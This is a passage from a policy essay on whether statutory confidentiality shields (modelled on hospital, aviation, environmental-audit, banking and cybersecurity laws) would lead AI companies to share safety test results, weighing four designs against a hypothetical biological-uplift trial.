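Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports and analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the federal health department. The organisation studies them and gives advice. Plaintiffs cannot obtain this material in discovery or use it as evidence, and the hospital does not waive the protection by sharing it. A narrow exception applies in criminal cases.

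The protection excludes patients' medical records and anything the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. Courts have disagreed about documents that serve two purposes. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect reports of medical errors that state law required the hospital to make. A similar federal law for AI might therefore not protect the test summaries that SB 53 requires.

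In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This is decent evidence that a firm shield gets hospitals to share. It is much weaker evidence that the law made patients safer, because the inspector general relied on the hospitals' opinions and did not compare injuries with and without the law.

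In aviation, the person who files a report gets more protection than the company does. Under the NASA reporting system, a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or pilots who committed another violation in the previous five years. NASA has received roughly two million reports since 1976, which suggests that pilots trust the system, though nobody knows how many would have reported without the protection.

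Airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A federal statute limits what the FAA may release publicly from these programmes, but courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain the reports. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a Florida federal court gave pilots' reports a qualified privilege in 1997. A Kentucky federal court refused to recognise such a privilege in 2008, after a Comair crash that killed 49 people. Airlines still run these programmes, so employees and companies will evidently report some hazards without a guarantee against discovery.

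### Environmental audits

The best evidence on statutory shields comes from environmental law. Oregon passed the first environmental-audit privilege in 1993, and by August 1999, 24 states had a privilege law, an immunity law or both. A privilege law typically lets a company withhold an audit of its own compliance from regulators, the public and the courts. An immunity law waives penalties for violations that a company finds through an audit and then reports.

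The National Conference of State Legislatures, which advises state lawmakers, surveyed managers at 988 factories to test whether these laws led companies to audit more (Stoner and Miller, 1999, *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*). The factories were in three groups of states: those with a privilege or immunity law, those with only an official policy to encourage auditing, and those with neither.

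| | States with a law | States with a policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories auditing four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Factories auditing at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

The differences in auditing between the groups were not statistically significant. In the states with a law, 62 percent of managers who knew about it said it had made no difference to their audits. Inspections did motivate them, and 90 percent of auditing factories said that finding violations before an inspector did was a very important reason to audit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had seen this too, when 12 of 22 small steel mills disclosed violations after it wrote to them offering reduced penalties for doing so and announced inspections for the following year.

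Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed privilege laws and paid for the survey, though it did not design the questions. Only 41 percent of the factories responded. All of them held major environmental permits and most already audited, so there was little room for a law to increase auditing. State laws also couldn't stop the EPA from enforcing federal law, so a federal shield might reassure companies more. The survey counted audits but didn't measure how frankly people wrote them, which many lawyers say a privilege improves.

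Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, followed toxic emissions from 93 industries in all 50 states between 1989 and 2003, allowing for lasting differences between industries and states. They estimated that privilege laws cut emissions by about 8 to 16 percent, depending on the statistical model, and that complete immunity raised them by about 5 to 12 percent. They argue that both kinds of law encourage companies to look for problems, but complete immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent them. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), found both effects in the same directions.

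If the two effects add up, a state with both privilege and immunity laws would have cut emissions by only about 4 percent. Twenty of the 24 states with privilege laws in the data also had immunity laws, so it is hard to be confident about the effect of privilege alone. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) found a similar split in data on about 9,500 hazardous-waste facilities. Regulators were less likely to inspect facilities in states with privilege alone, and more likely to inspect them in states that also gave immunity.

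The companies that come forward may not be the ones with the worst problems. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer toxic releases, but only if they already had clean records. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites research showing that over 90 percent of the violations companies disclosed to the EPA under its disclosure policy concerned reporting or record-keeping. A shield for AI companies could likewise produce many reports of minor incidents while an alarming biology result went unreported.

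### Banks and cyber threats

Banking has the simplest shield. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), added in 2006, a bank can give privileged material to a federal, state or foreign banking supervisor without waiving privilege against anyone else. The bank doesn't have to fix anything in return. The rule doesn't make any new documents privileged, so plaintiffs can still demand the same ordinary business records as before.

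When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it forgot to add the bureau to the list of regulators that banks can give privileged files to without waiving privilege. Bank lawyers worried about the omission, and Congress corrected it in 2012. This shows that lawyers care about such a rule, but no study seems to have measured how much more banks share because of it. Bank supervisors can also demand documents, so the rule mainly makes it safer for banks to comply. No American agency has comparable power to examine AI companies.

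The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to voluntarily share technical information about cyber threats and defences with each other or with the government. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the Act exempts shared information from open-records laws, limits liability for the act of sharing, and protects against waiver of privilege. The privilege protection covers only sharing with the federal government. Companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat before sharing.

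As of early December 2026, the law is due to expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House's defence bill would extend it for ten years but the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal to include limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

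The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, which accidentally tested whether companies need its shield. A security executive quoted by Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, said some organisations paused sharing entirely until the protections returned. Computer Weekly judged that the effect on sharing had been limited. Both accounts could be right, because most companies would not change their habits over a short gap that they expected Congress to close. Congress later made the renewal retroactive, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, which protected the companies that had kept sharing.

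An AI company might use this law to share information about a software weakness that its model discovered, but it could not use the law to share the uplift trial's results, because biology results are not information about a cyber threat.

### Proposals for AI companies

Schwarcz and colleagues proposed keeping cyberattack investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer directs them, so companies would no longer have a reason to put lawyers in charge. In exchange, the company would have to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis of the attack. Applied to AI, this would let the safety team write its own report and send it to the engineers, while a court or regulator could still get the test data.

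Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to giving AI developers a full shield, but it would cover only reports to the Commerce Department and material made solely to prepare them. That limit resembles the one in the hospital law and would probably lead to the same arguments about documents with two purposes. The bill expires if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

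Other measures protect companies from liability without keeping their documents secret. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from civil suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use AI for their clients. Developers would have to publish documentation about the model, including its known limits, and update it within 30 days of discovering a new way the model fails. They would get no protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. The bill would not cover a biological attack, but unlike the secrecy-based shields, it would reward companies for publishing.

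Texas has enacted a narrower protection. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red teaming. The state attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Neither provision affects suits that injured people bring under other laws.

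Brundage and colleagues would limit their proposed safe harbour to auditors and researchers who follow disclosed rules for testing and reporting problems responsibly. They also point out that, without waiting for legislation, developers could promise not to retaliate against critics. This would protect the contracted evaluator in the running example from the company, but the company still could not show the evaluator a privileged memo without risking waiver.

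### Four shields for the uplift trial

Suppose Congress passes a shield that applies in both federal and state courts. The company in the running example then releases its model without waiting for the new filter, and victims of a biological attack sue. The shield's design determines what evidence the victims can use in court.

| Design | Closest existing law | What becomes safer to share | What the victims lose |
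|---|---|---|---|
| Full privilege | Hospital error reports | The whole assessment | The results and the advice to delay |
| No waiver by sharing with named overseers | Bank supervision | The general counsel's memo | Very little, since the memo was already privileged |
| Protection for analysis but not facts | Federal air-crash reports | Recommendations and outsiders' opinions | The advice to delay and any warnings from advisors |
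| Protection conditional on fixing the hazard | Colorado's audit law | The assessment, if the company fixes the problem | Nothing here, because the company did not fix it |

**Full privilege** would let the company show the report to all five outsiders without having to give it to plaintiffs. The victims could still use chat logs and test the public model themselves, but they might never learn that the company's own trial had predicted the danger. They would probably lose their best chance of punitive damages, as the Ninth Circuit warned in *Dowling*. If the statute followed ordinary privilege law, victims who knew whom to ask could still question the testers about what they saw.

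**A no-waiver rule** most directly addresses the lawyers' main objection to sharing. The trustee, the evaluator and the council member could read the memo, including the general counsel's opinion that the release was reckless. The victims would be no worse off than if the company had kept the memo to itself, and they could still demand the testers' report.

However, the rule would also give companies more reason to run safety work through lawyers. At present, a company that does this has to choose between keeping privilege and showing the results to outsiders. Under the new rule it could do both, and victims who sued would get less of the underlying work if a judge accepted the claim of privilege. The statute should therefore exclude test results from the protection and name the overseers, so that a company can't choose a friendly consultant for the role.

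**Protecting analysis but not facts** has a precedent in air crash investigations. Federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from civil damages suits, but litigants can use its investigators' factual reports. Under a similar rule for AI, the victims would get the transcripts, scores and comparison between the two groups. They would have to pay an expert to explain what these meant, and could not show the jury that the company's own testers had recommended a delay.

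This design deals well with the extra risk that sharing creates, such as the risk that a biologist on the advisory council writes a letter calling the release reckless. But it protects the letter even if management ignored it. Courts would also have to decide whether a sentence like "the model crosses our risk threshold" is a fact or an opinion, when it could be both.

**Conditional protection** is the most attractive option for people who worry about impunity. Colorado's law protects an audit only if the company discloses and corrects the violations it finds, according to *Environmental Audits* by the Independence Institute, a think tank that supports such laws. Under a similar rule, the victims in the example would get the AI company's full report because it released its model without the filter. If it had installed the filter and an attacker still got through, the victims would not get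 the original report, including its evidence that the danger was serious enough to need a better fix.

It is harder to tell whether an AI company has fixed a dangerous capability than whether a factory has repaired a leaking pipe, because a fix such as a new filter might stop only nine attackers in ten. If a court decides years later whether that was enough, the testers can't know when they write their report whether the shield will cover the report. An independent evaluator could certify the fix before release, but the company would have a strong interest in choosing a lenient evaluator.

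The condition also gives the most help to companies that need it least, since a company that fixed the danger can already use its report in its defence. A company facing an expensive repair is the most afraid of its own report, and conditional protection does not remove that fear.

### The penalty for doing nothing

The strongest reason to oppose a shield is that it could remove the penalty for knowing about a danger and ignoring it. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, hiding the report cut the company's expected cost of doing nothing from $81 million to $16 million. A company with full privilege could ask five outsiders for advice, be told by all five to wait, and release the model anyway, knowing that no jury would read their advice.

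Supporters reply that without a shield, companies may not write the reports at all. Lawyers who handle cyberattacks told researchers that they asked for fewer written reports after the Capital One ruling. Supporters argue that a shield would therefore deny plaintiffs evidence that would not have existed without it, while the reports could warn engineers of problems and lead to safer models for everyone else.

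The reply is much more convincing for opinions than for test results. AI companies will have transcripts and scores from their tests even without a shield, just as most factories audited themselves with or without a privilege. But a lawyer can easily keep a blunt recommendation out of a report. A shield for recommendations could therefore preserve valuable advice that might otherwise be left out, while one for raw results would mostly hide information that companies were going to collect anyway.

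Secrecy is also a clumsy way to encourage testing. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) separates the problem of getting a company to look for a hazard from that of getting it to fix what it finds, and proposes making fines depend on how hard the company looked. For AI, that would mean a lower penalty for a company that ran a thorough uplift trial and a higher one for a company that avoided it, with the report open to the court in both cases. A legal duty to test would also push companies to look for hazards. It would be especially useful alongside conditional protection, which does little to persuade a company to look for a hazard that might be expensive to fix.

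None of the four designs would do much about commercial secrecy, Anthropic's usual reason for withholding material. Other companies have not said whether the risk of lawsuits keeps them from sharing, so it is hard to predict how many would share more if Congress removed that risk.

Legislators could find out whether a shield increases sharing if they arranged in advance to measure it. When the National Conference of State Legislatures asked state agencies whether their audit laws had increased auditing, the agencies generally couldn't tell because they didn't know how much auditing companies did. An AI shield could start as a no-waiver rule with an expiry date, and require companies to report confidentially how many assessments they showed to outside advisors in the year before it took effect and in each year after.
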